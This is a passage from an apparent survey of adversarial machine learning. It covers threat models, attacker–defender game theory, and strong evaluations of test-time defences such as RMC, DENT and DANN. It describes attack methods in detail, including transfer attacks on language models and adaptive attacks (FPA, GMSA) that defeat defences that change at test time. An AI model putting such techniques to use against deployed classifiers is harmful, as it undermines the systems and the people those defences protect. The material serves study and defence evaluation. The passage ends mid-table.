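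A fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second condition. Suppose an attacker who has the weights calculates that the undefended model would give a picture the scores 2.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and −1.0 for ship. The defended system returns 1.4, 0.9 and −0.7. Subtracting the calculated scores from the returned ones gives the secret vector, (−0.6, 0.4, 0.3). Because the vector never changes, the attacker can remove it from every later output after a single query.

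Returning only labels would slow this attacker only slightly. The attacker can take two pictures with different labels and repeatedly halve the path between them to find a point where the label switches, say from cat to dog. The two defended scores are equal there, so the difference between the vector's cat and dog entries must offset the difference between the scores the attacker has calculated. Labels depend only on such differences, so with ten classes the attacker can learn everything about the vector that affects a label from nine suitable boundary points.

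A model's weights make a poor secret by the same two conditions. Replacing them means retraining, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Retraining may not undo the damage either, because attacks built on one trained copy of a network can transfer to another, as Mądry and colleagues found. Attackers can also learn a good deal about a model without a leak, by querying it. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who train a surrogate model to imitate the target and use the target's answers to improve it.

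### The realism objection

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers make only small changes. Apruzzese and colleagues questioned how much real attackers know and whether they use gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined a commercial phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks they saw were old and took little effort, and nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20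 used cropping.

However, the sample includes only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful gradient attack can leave a classifier highly confident in the wrong answer, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. The researchers acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to prove how an attacker produced a given page. On a 2023 poster by Apruzzese and colleagues, they also say that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet.

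Their other evidence concerns the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors whose code they couldn't see. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winning team of two used only 320 queries, but took 42 days and relied on detailed knowledge of web pages. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The head of AI at the security company Sophos similarly says that building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature takes more resources than optimising the adversarial example.

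Real systems also surround the model with other defences. At Facebook, a spammer had to get past checks for automated behaviour, for fake or stolen accounts and for unusual activity before a deep network assessed the content of a post. The check for automated behaviour stops attackers who send many queries in a short time. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. A white-box test of the deep network alone would be a poor measure of the chance of getting spam onto the site.

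*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for network intrusion detectors, because attackers don't have the model's gradients and outsiders can't normally query it. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model the more practical threat.

### Replies to the objection

Many attackers can get the weights. Developers publish some models openly, and other developers build products on them. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* noted in 2017 that users were deploying trained networks directly from online collections, where an attacker could download the same network. A study cited by Apruzzese and colleagues found that 41% of mobile apps that use machine learning did not protect their models at all.

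Models can also leak or be stolen. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example of a leaked model. A company that relies on secret weights is therefore assuming that they will stay secret for as long as the system is in use.

Attackers who don't have a model's weights can build an attack using another model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were transfer attacks, built with white-box methods that computed gradients on open models.

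Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared success rates that recent papers reported against undefended ImageNet models:

| What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The weights | 95.6% to 100% |
| Scores from queries | 98.5% |
| Labels from queries | 99.5% |
| Neither weights nor queries (transfer) | 19.1% to 93.5% |

The attacks used different distance measures and sometimes different models, so small differences in their results mean little. But hiding the weights clearly did not protect these models from an attacker who could send queries. The comparison can't show how much secrecy helps a defended model, and none of the attacks in the survey used knowledge of a defence.

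An attacker may also find the same weakness without any gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as following much the same search as a gradient attack but picking candidate changes at random. In this model, gradients save the attacker effort but are not necessary for the attack.

The remaining reply is that white-box evaluation is useful even when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues count worst-case testing as a goal in itself, because the world can produce inputs that nobody foresaw. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A determined attacker with full knowledge might find it. If even that attacker fails, that is strong evidence that chance won't produce a failure either, at least within the changes that the threat model allows.

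These replies justify white-box testing, but its results still don't predict real attacks. A model that is robust to every white-box attacker under a threat model is also robust to less informed attackers under the same limits. A failure shows only that an attacker with enough knowledge could break the model, and a company may sensibly spend its money on defending against blurred logos first. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should test against attackers with perfect knowledge, but they also see value in defences that stop only less informed attackers, who are more common. A cheap defence of this kind can be worth deploying if its designers state which attackers it is meant to stop.

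### What evaluators get to see

An evaluator can have more or less access than a likely attacker. Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors of AI systems should have white-box access even if the public can only ever send queries. They point out that many black-box attacks use thousands of queries to estimate gradients that an auditor with the weights could compute directly. White-box auditors can also alter the model's internal values, which no user could do. A model that withstands such changes gives stronger assurance than one that withstands altered inputs alone.

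White-box access gives an attacker less of an advantage against language models. Text is made of discrete symbols, so an attacker can't adjust a word slightly along a gradient, as they could a pixel, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive. They still want both kinds of test because each finds different failures. Black-box methods often produce attacks in natural language, while gradient methods can find seemingly nonsensical strings that a person would be very unlikely to try.

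"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" defines white-box access as the ability to see a model's weights, internal values and gradients, and to train the model further. Access to the training data, the source code and the developer's own test results is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. An auditor could therefore have full white-box access to a model and still lack documents describing its defences. An auditor who can only query the system can't even test a filter separately from the model behind it.

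As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of leading proprietary systems had received only black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors more access while keeping the weights on the developer's servers. For example, auditors could use an interface that lets them run any white-box test but not copy the model, or they could work on the developer's premises.

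An auditor who can only send queries cannot run PGD on the model, and a clean result from such a black-box audit gives no information about what an attacker with the weights could do. *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), written by someone whose company carries out black-box audits, disputes that they are inadequate. It rejects much of the paper's account of their limits as the view of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia.

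## What it means for the defender to know the attack, and who moves last

A white-box attacker knows the defence, and many defenders hope to even things up by knowing the attack. That can mean three different things:

- The defender knows the attacker's algorithm, for example 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.
- The defender has samples of what the algorithm produces, such as last month's spam.
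- The defender sees the actual altered input and can still change the model before answering.

Knowing the attack algorithm does little to help the defender by itself, because changing the model also changes the adversarial examples that projected gradient descent (PGD) produces. Adversarial training accounts for this by generating new examples as the model changes, but if the attack it uses is weak, the model may resist only that attack.

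Samples of an attack are most useful to the defender when the attack ignores the defender's model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any such attack amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender can collect examples and train on them. Several published detectors found adversarial examples by their statistical traces in this way, until Carlini and Wagner broke many of these detectors. Once the attack depends on the detector, the defender no longer has a fixed distribution to learn. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules in each paper might have avoided this cycle.

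Seeing the altered image also helps the defender less than one might expect. The defender has neither the original image nor the correct label, so they still have to guess whether anyone tampered with the image, and how.

### Who moves first

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, observed that the white-box setting implies an order of moves, which many papers never state. An attacker can know the weights only if the defender has already chosen them, so the defender moves first. Goodfellow called this order extremely difficult for the defender and the main reason the problem was unsolved. If the attacker moves first, the defender trains on the attacks and usually wins. Text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots, are an example. The website is the attacker because it is trying to fool a neural network, and it has to show its images first. Networks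 have been able to read them since 2013.

Biggio and Roli describe a similar contrast between reactive and proactive security. In a reactive arms race, attackers study the deployed system and craft an attack, then the designer studies it and adds a countermeasure. Spam filtering developed this way. Spammers misspelled telltale words and added innocent ones, and in 2005 they began to hide the message inside an image. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in images. Spammers then covered their images with random noise like that in a CAPTCHA, and designers trained classifiers on the images' visual features.

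Before deployment, a proactive designer acts as both attacker and defender, listing threats, simulating attacks, adding countermeasures where necessary, and repeating the process. A white-box evaluation is one of these simulated attacks. The case for it is that a reactive defender moves last against old attacks but first against new ones, and so can't prevent an attack that nobody has seen. However, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that in certain abstract models a reactive defender can compete with a proactive one. The reactive defender does this by repeatedly updating the model to keep the defender's total loss close to that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

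### A game with two models

A small game shows how much the order of moves matters. The defender has two models, A and B, which both label a certain picture correctly. Within the budget, the attacker can use perturbation a, which fools only A, or perturbation b, which fools only B. We assume for now that no perturbation within the budget fools both.

| Perturbation | Model A | Model B | Fresh coin flip between A and B |
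|---|---|---|---|
| a | wrong | right | right half the time |
| b | right | wrong | right half the time |
| c | wrong | wrong | always wrong |

If the attacker moves last, they see which model the defender chose and choose the perturbation that fools it, so robust accuracy is 0%. If the defender moves last and knows which perturbation the attacker chose, the defender picks the other model and robust accuracy is 100%. If the defender picks a model by flipping a fair coin after the attacker has committed, robust accuracy is 50% whichever perturbation the attacker chose. If the defender instead flips the coin once before deployment and the attacker learns the result, robust accuracy returns to 0%.

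If the attacker can use c, robust accuracy is 0% whoever moves last, and choosing a model by coin flip doesn't help. Moving last or choosing at random helps the defender only to the extent that no single perturbation fools all the models the defender can choose from. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so perturbations like c are common.

Without c, the first two results are the two ways of ordering a minimum and a maximum. Let the error be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

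defender first: min over models of ( max over perturbations of error ) = 1

attacker first: max over perturbations of ( min over models of error ) = 0

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, because a player who moves last and knows the other's choice does at least as well as when moving first. The difference between these values is the duality gap, which here is as large as possible.

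Choosing by coin flip is a mixed strategy, a rule that selects among several options with stated probabilities. If the defender uses A with probability p, the error is p against a and 1 − p against b, so the worst-case error is lowest at p = 1/2. An attacker who has to move first can also flip a coin between a and b, and a defender who knows the probabilities but not the outcome then has an error of 50%. When both sides can mix, the order no longer matters and the duality gap is zero.

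Robust accuracy must be defined carefully for a randomised model. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) explains that a fixed set of adversarial examples is no longer meaningful, because the same input may fool the model on one draw and not on the next. The evaluator has to find, for each image, the perturbation with the highest average error over the draws. Choosing the worst perturbation separately for each draw would assume that the attacker knows the draw in advance. In the two-model game, this mistake would lower the measured robust accuracy from 50% to 0%.

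### When seeing the input is not enough

The 100% in the two-model game requires the defender to know which perturbation the attacker used. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example in which this requirement is an obstacle. Every input is a number. Half the inputs belong to the negative class and are all at 0. The other half belong to the positive class and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1.

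The defender has two classifiers. One answers "positive" only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. Each has a clean accuracy of 75% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Choosing between them by coin flip raises robust accuracy to 25%, because an attacker can move a negative to −1 or to 1, but either move fools only one classifier. The attacker can still make both classifiers wrong on every positive by moving it to 0, where both answer "negative".

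If the attacker always moves negatives to 1 and the defender knows it, the defender can use the first classifier alone and reach 50% accuracy. If the attacker instead moves each negative to −1 or 1 by a coin flip, accuracy falls back to 25%. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

This equilibrium depends on limiting the defender to those two classifiers. A classifier that always answers "positive" would be right 50% of the time whatever the attacker did. No defender can guarantee more, even by moving last with full knowledge of the attacker's strategy, because the attacker can put every input at 0, making positives and negatives indistinguishable.

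### Randomised classifiers in theory and in practice

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a more general two-class game in which the attacker is penalized slightly for each input it moves, or for how far it moves them. They proved that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of non-random strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

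The reason is that each side's best response changes the other's. The attacker does best to move positives near the decision boundary across it and leave the others alone. That leaves no positives in the strip they came from, so if it holds even a few negatives, the defender does better to relabel it negative. Relabelling moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't produce a perfect defence in this game, because a new optimal attack always exists after training. The result also limits the attacker, since an attack designed to work on every classifier is never as good as one tailored to a particular classifier.

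They then proved that a randomised classifier can beat any deterministic one in the worst case. The defender finds the best attack on the original classifier, adds a second classifier that is the best response to that attack, and picks between the two at random with suitable probabilities. In an example with a few points, the attacker starts with 8 successful attacks. Adversarial training reduces this to 7, and the mixture reduces it to an average of 6.5.

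This proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise. Meunier and colleagues dropped both that assumption and the penalty, and showed that the duality gap is zero when both sides may use any mixed strategy. Once the defender has fixed a mixture, the attacker gains nothing by randomising. A defence can still be poor when the gap is zero. In the two-model game with c, the gap is zero and robust accuracy is 0% whichever side moves first.

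Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two networks for CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially, then used ordinary training to fit the second to adversarial examples against the first. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. It kept 55% accuracy under PGD adapted to the mixture, with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

The apparent gain came from the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, built such mixtures with five network designs. On the smallest of their standard residual networks they got these results:

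| System | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| one adversarially trained network | PGD | 45.7% |
| mixture of two networks | PGD adapted to the mixture | 61.1% |
| mixture of two networks | ARC, designed for mixtures | 40.7% |

The adapted PGD raises the average loss of the two networks, but a higher average loss does not always mean more wrong answers. Take a positive input (0.8, 0.8) and an ℓ2 budget of 1. Model A answers "positive" if the first number is above 0, and model B if the second is. Lowering either number by 1 fools one model, so a coin flip between them is right half the time. An attack on the average loss instead lowers both numbers by 0.71, which fools neither model but gives a higher average cross-entropy loss (about 0.65, compared with 0.58 when one model is fooled). The robust accuracy measured with PGD on this input would therefore be 100%.

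ARC instead goes through the models one at a time, looking for a change to the input that fools each, and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, the defender did best against ARC by always using the adversarially trained network rather than a mixture.

The same researchers later worked out exactly when two models are better than one. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates under attack, and r is the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but can't fool both with the same perturbation. Mixing helps if, and only if,

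r > |e₁ − e₂|

The best choice is then a fair coin, which reduces the error to (e₁ + e₂ − r) / 2. In the two-model game, e₁, e₂ and r are all 1, so the error is 1/2. With c, r is 0, so mixing doesn't help. Two models that each fail on 50% of inputs under attack, with r at 20%, would fail on 40% as a mixture.

The condition also explains why the mixture of Pinot and colleagues did so badly. Their second network has no robustness, so e₂ is 1. If the first fails on about 54% of inputs, as in the table, r has to exceed 46% to meet the condition, but it can't be more than 54%. Nearly every input on which the first network fails would therefore have to lack a perturbation that fools both. At best, mixing two models halves the error of the worse one. Dbouk and Shanbhag did train better mixtures, which matched the robustness of adversarial training and of ordinary ensembles with less computation.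 Interest in the approach continues, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) counts randomised attackers and classifiers among the important alternatives to deterministic attack models.

### One round against a defence that adapts

In the games so far, the defender chooses between finished models. Some newer defences update the model on the test inputs themselves. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, set out a game for such defences. "Transduction" here means learning from the unlabelled inputs that the model has to classify. One round goes as follows:

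1. Training. The defender trains a base model F on a labelled training set D. This step is optional.
2. Attack. The attacker receives a clean test batch with its labels, and also knows F, D and the defender's update procedure, written Γ. The attacker alters each input within the budget, which gives a labelled batch V′, and sends the defender the inputs without the labels, U′.
3. Adaptation. The defender runs Γ on F, D and U′ to get a new model, F*.
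4. Scoring. A referee, who has the labels, measures how well F* classifies the altered batch. Its performance on other inputs doesn't count.

The attacker's problem is therefore

max over V′ of L( Γ(F, D, U′), V′ )

where L is the attacker's measure of success. The altered inputs appear twice, once as the material from which the defender makes the new model and once as the test of it. Against a static defence, the model stays the same while PGD searches. Here every change to the inputs may also change the model, so the attacker needs a batch that fools the model that the batch itself produces.

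The same framework covers simpler defences. If the defender has no update procedure, the game is the usual white-box one. Γ can also clean the inputs and pass them to a fixed model. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, includes randomised smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to several copies of an input and combines the predictions. The noise is private randomness. If the system used only a few noise samples, an attacker who knew them in advance could easily fool it.

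The defender acts last in this game, but the attacker makes the last free choice, because the defender commits to a rule Γ before the attacker chooses a batch. Apart from private randomness, Γ determines how the defender reacts to any batch. Suppose that under Γ the defender inspects a batch and then uses either model A or model B for all of it. If every picture carries perturbation a, which makes only A fail, a defender with a good rule uses B and gets everything right. An attacker who knows the rule can put a on half the pictures and b, which makes only B fail, on the other half, so that either model gets half the batch wrong.

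If a defence treats each input separately and uses no randomness or memory, the usual definition of robust accuracy still applies when the defence adapts last, because the whole procedure, including the adaptation, is a fixed function from inputs to labels. The defence may still be much harder to attack, because the gradient of the base model is no longer the gradient of the whole system.

### Many rounds

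A deployed system receives many batches, and some defences carry information from one to the next. Chen and colleagues discuss RMC, which adapts to one input at a time and carries the updated model into the next round. They also discuss DENT, which adjusts some of the network's parameters to each batch but always starts again from the original model.

For a defence with memory, the threat model has to state whether its intermediate states leak, such as stored test inputs and the updated models from earlier rounds. The attacker knows the original model but can't always reconstruct the later ones by simulation, because the defender may have used private randomness to produce them. If the states leak, the attacker knows the exact model with which the next round begins; otherwise, the attacker has to prepare for a range of possible models. Chen and colleagues test only the case without leaks,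 which is harder for the attacker. A defender who relies on the states staying secret should show that attackers can't work them out from the system's answers.

The threat model also has to specify who orders the batches. In a naturally ordered game, the attacker has to alter and forward batches in the order they arrive. In an adversarially ordered game, the attacker can collect many inputs first, group them freely and send the most damaging sequence. For instance, an attacker might fill a whole batch with pictures of one class if that skews the update. According to Chen and colleagues, all earlier work had considered only the natural order, which favours the defender.

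The test set attack, which uses unmodified images, becomes far more damaging if the attacker can repeat an input. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that is wrong on 2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An attacker with 10,000 attempts needs about 50 to find a mistake and can then submit that image for the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate under attack to about 99.5%. To hold that rate to 5%, the classifier would need to be wrong on only about one in 10,000 ordinary images.

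A randomised model with fixed probabilities is only a partial defence. The attacker has to record how often each input succeeds, but if the model misclassifies any input more than half the time, repeating that input gives a long-run error rate above 50%. Goodfellow therefore recommends models that keep changing after deployment. This is more urgent when a failed attempt carries little risk for the attacker. Someone who tries to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest each time, while someone testing fake images on a detector from anonymous accounts risks very little.

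In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) simulated repeated play on CIFAR-10. The defender answered each query with a model picked at random from up to six, and the attacker took one PGD step per turn, for at most 20 turns. In general the attacker always won, and adversarial training only slightly delayed the win. The researchers attribute this to gradients that the models share, which let one perturbation fool several of them. But the rules also favoured the attacker, who needed only one wrong answer. Even without any perturbation like c, a defender who flips a coin between A and B would survive 20 attempts with a or b only about once in a million games.

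### Why mutual knowledge need not go on forever

If the attacker knows the defence and the defender knows the attack, it may seem that each side must reason about the other endlessly. In the two-model game, a defender who expects attack a chooses model B, an attacker who foresees this plays attack b, a defender who foresees that chooses model A, and so on.

A white-box evaluation stops this regress by letting each side know the other's procedure, though not necessarily its next move. Γ specifies what the defender will do with every possible batch, including batches designed by someone who knows Γ. The attacker can run a private copy of Γ and search for the batch with the worst result. The defender may know the full search algorithm, but changing Γ in response starts a new evaluation. Only future moves, private randomness and, if the threat model specifies it, the defender's stored state remain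 hidden.

If both sides choose at the same time, a mixed equilibrium has the same effect. A defender loses nothing by announcing that a fair coin flip will decide between A and B. Even if the attacker knows the probabilities, and knows that the defender knows this, the attacker can't do better than 50% without knowing c, the result of the flip.

The regress returns when designers revise their defences after each attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2004 model of spam filtering by Dalvi and colleagues in which equilibria quickly became too complex to compute. Dalvi and colleagues had the two sides take turns instead. The defender trains on clean data, the attacker finds the best attack on the resulting model, the defender trains the best response to that attack, and so on. Each turn needs its own evaluation, because a model that resists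 the previous attack may fail against the next.

### The objection that nobody has this much knowledge

Rios Insua and colleagues object to the assumption of common knowledge, under which each player knows the other's goals and beliefs as well as their options. They consider this unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to hide information. When the defender moves first, the attacker can observe the defence. But to predict the attacker's response, the defender has to know what the attacker wants and how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is. Even models in which players are unsure of each other usually assume that both sides agree on the probabilities.

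Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, replaces this knowledge with the defender's own probabilities. The defender chooses the defence d that maximises

Σ p(a | d) · u(d, a), summed over all attacks a

Here p(a | d) is the probability the defender assigns to the attacker responding to d with attack a, and u(d, a) is the value of the outcome to the defender. To estimate p, the defender describes a range of possible attackers with different goals and beliefs, draws many at random, works out each one's best attack and counts how often each attack comes up.

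Suppose the defender in the two-model game concludes that 90% of attackers facing A would find a, but only 30% of those facing B would find b. The rest fail. Using A then gives an expected accuracy of 10% and using B gives 70%, so the defender uses B. The coin flip guarantees 50%, as long as c doesn't exist. Using B has a higher expected accuracy but no guarantee, and if someone publishes a tool that finds b, accuracy could fall to 0%.

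This approach also leads to a regress when neither side sees the other's choice. To predict the attack, the defender must predict what the attacker expects the defence to be, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Rios Insua and colleagues continue this reasoning until the defender has no information left to form a judgement, and suggest using a distribution at that level that favours no particular answer.

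The objection is strong against using an equilibrium to forecast what real attackers will do. It is much weaker against robust accuracy as a measure, because robust accuracy is a worst case and requires no knowledge of the attacker's goals. Rios Insua and colleagues think that almost nobody except an insider has perfect knowledge, but they allow that white-box assumptions can be useful when the system moves first and attackers have time to study it. A defender choosing between two defences for a particular market may still do better with their probabilities. But an evaluator who reports the resulting 70% as robust accuracy would be claiming something about the attackers as well as the model, and anyone who found b could refute it.

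## Defences that change at test time under strong evaluation

A test-time defence reacts to an input after the attacker has chosen it. Researchers reported far higher robust accuracy for many such defences than for the underlying static models, but most of the gains disappeared when attacks targeted the whole defence, including its updates.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, divide these defences by what they change. Input purification alters the picture, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes, and passes it to a fixed model. Model adaptation leaves the picture alone and alters the model's weights or internal values. Chen and colleagues, whose game for defences that learn from the test batch appeared in the previous section, tested three cases of model adaptation:

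- Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) handles one picture at a time. It finds the 1,024 most similar pictures in a stored set of clean and adversarial training examples, trains the model further on those, and then classifies the picture.
- Defensive entropy minimisation (DENT) adjusts only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers. Six small steps make the model more confident about each picture while keeping the predictions for the batch spread over the classes.
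- A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is a tool for moving a classifier from one kind of data to another, which Chen and colleagues tried as a defence. For each batch, the defender trains a new network on the labelled training pictures and the unlabelled test pictures. One part of the network tries to tell the two sources apart, while the rest learns features that make this impossible.

### Why standard attacks misjudge these defences

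When a defence updates its model at test time, the loss depends on the outcome of a training run. To get a gradient for PGD, the attacker would have to differentiate through that run, which generally isn't possible. Evaluators therefore tended to attack the original model and submit the resulting inputs to the defence. But a batch that defeats the original model may produce an updated model that classifies it correctly, and if the defence uses private randomness, the same batch can produce many different models.

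A purifier keeps the model fixed, but it may process the image in dozens of steps. Gradients through that many steps can vanish or explode, and computing them can take more memory than the evaluator has. Evaluators often work around this with BPDA, which replaces the hard-to-differentiate part of the defence with a simple approximation when computing gradients. The approximation tends to get worse as the procedure gets longer.

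An attack tool's default output can make a defence look stronger than it is. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example. The designers of SODEF, a defence that adds a layer governed by a differential equation, ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained model and tested their defence on the output. Since the model was fairly robust, most of these pictures were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated this procedure, SODEF's robust accuracy was 60.9%. When they instead used every perturbation that raised the loss, including those that had failed to fool the model without SODEF, it fell to 52.2%, below that model's own 53.9%.

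### Two attacks that anticipate the update

Chen and colleagues first tried the Fixed Point Attack (FPA), which lets the attacker play out the defender's reaction:

1. Start with the defender's base model.
2. Use PGD to find the altered batch that does the most damage to the current model.
3. Run the defender's update procedure on that batch to get a new current model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
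5. Submit the batch that did the most damage to the model it produced.

A single round of this is an ordinary transfer attack. By running more rounds, the attacker hopes to reach a batch that fools the model that results from it. The weakness is in step 2, because the attacker may learn little about the next model from a batch aimed at the latest one.

The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) changes only that step. It searches for a batch that works against all the models produced so far, including the base model. GMSA-AVG maximises the average loss over these models, while GMSA-MIN maximises the lowest of their losses, so the batch has to work against every model.

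The two-model game shows the difference. Suppose the defender inspects a batch and uses whichever of models A and B suits it better. Perturbation a fools only A, b fools only B, and c fools both, but c raises the loss on each model less than the specialised perturbation does:

| Perturbation | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.55 |
| b | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.55 |
| c | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

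The Fixed Point Attack (FPA) attacks model A with perturbation a, and the defender switches to model B. FPA then attacks B with perturbation b, and the defender switches back to A. This cycle can repeat forever, with measured robust accuracy staying at 100%. The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps a list of the models it has seen, which includes both A and B after one round. It then chooses perturbation c, which works against both models, so switching no longer helps the defender.

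Chen and colleagues put the general idea as a search for

max over U′ of ( min over Ū near U′ of L( Γ(Ū), U′ ) )

where Γ is the update procedure, U′ is the batch the attacker submits and Ū is any similar batch. The attacker wants a batch that defeats a whole neighbourhood of possible models. This looks harder than defeating one, but the batch that trains the model no longer has to be the batch that tests it, which makes the search easier to carry out. It also relies on adversarial examples transferring between similar models.

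### What the attacks did to RMC, DENT and DANN

In the CIFAR-10 results below, which use a perturbation budget of 8/255, the AutoAttack and PGD columns give accuracy on examples built against a static model.

| Defence | Static model | AutoAttack | PGD | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary base model | 0.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| RMC, adversarially trained base model | 44.3% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 42.5% | 39.6% |
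| DENT, adversarially trained base model | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% | 8.6% |

RMC appeared to make an ordinary model almost immune to attack, but the model turned out to have very little robustness. On an adversarially trained model, RMC raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9% but lowered robust accuracy.

DENT's designers tested it by running AutoAttack directly on the defence. In that test, the base model in the table, published by Wu and others, scores 78.8% with DENT. The best attack lowered that to 59.3%, only 1.3 points above the same model without DENT. Across seven base models, the difference DENT made ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. I would not read much into the gains, because the figures without DENT come from AutoAttack, while the lowest figures with DENT come from a different set of attacks.

 

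DENT does even worse when the attacker chooses the order of the images. Chen and colleagues altered up to 256 images, sorted them by label and sent them in batches. The same model's accuracy under attack then fell to 50.3%, and all seven models did worse than their static versions. DENT pushes the predictions in a batch to cover all the classes, so a batch that contains only some of them probably moves the update in the wrong direction.

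The results for DANN justify the extra work in GMSA. DANN kept 54.0% accuracy under FPA, which would have made it look like a respectable defence, but only 5.5% under GMSA-AVG. Against RMC and DENT, however, attacking all the earlier models was little better than attacking only the last one. Neither version of GMSA is always stronger. On handwritten digits, DANN kept 79.4% accuracy under GMSA-AVG but 6.2% under GMSA-MIN.

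Some defences can also decline to answer. URejectron, by Goldwasser and others, learns to reject test inputs that differ from the training data, and comes with a proof for sufficiently simple model classes. With a deep network for traffic signs, it rejected adversarial examples from PGD, but Chen and colleagues evaded it with imperceptible changes from another standard attack. It also rejected slightly brightened pictures, even though the classifier labelled them with 98.9% accuracy. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) combines rejection with updating and reports better results than RMC or DANN. PGD and AutoAttack did poorly against this defence too, and a strong attack needed both GMSA and a loss that takes rejection into account.

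### Retraining with private randomness

One defence in the same study, transductive adversarial training, held up. The defender waits for the test batch, then adversarially trains a new network from scratch with new random values. Because of this randomness, an attacker who knows the training procedure still can't know the resulting network. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker ten networks trained the same way, used GMSA to attack all ten together, and checked whether the resulting inputs fooled an eleventh.

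| Attack | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on one static network | 45.3% |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 72.1% |
| PGD, transferred | 59.1% |
| FPA | 58.6% |
| GMSA-MIN | 57.8% |
| GMSA-AVG | 54.1% |

The top row of the table is ordinary adversarial training, and the other rows are the new defence. The new defence had higher robust accuracy under every attack tested, by at least 8.8 points. On handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 86.6% to 94.3%.

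Chen and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising, and it shows that private randomness can help against an attacker who prepares for it. It is weak evidence that learning from the test batch helps, because the benefit seems to come from the usual weakness of transfer attacks, in which the attacker has to fool a network that doesn't exist yet. The 54.1% is also only an upper bound, since an attack on a hundred networks might transfer better than one on ten. The defence needs a lot of computation, with 110 passes of adversarial training over the training set for each batch. A defender who reuses a network to save computation has only a static defence once the attacker obtains that network.

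An earlier version of the work has a better argument for learning from the test inputs themselves. Chen and colleagues combined adversarial training with a method related to DANN and raised CIFAR-10 robust accuracy from 41.1% to 53.5% under their strongest attacks, though this again required a lot of computation. They also proved that in one setting a defender who learns from the test batch can get some robustness where no static defender can get any. The proof does not show that deep networks have this advantage.

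### Nine defences, tested again

Croce and colleagues designed an attack for each of nine recent test-time defences. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, except those for closed-loop control, which use 2/255. Classification times are relative to the static model.

| Defence | Changes | Cost | Reported | Re-measured | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | model | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
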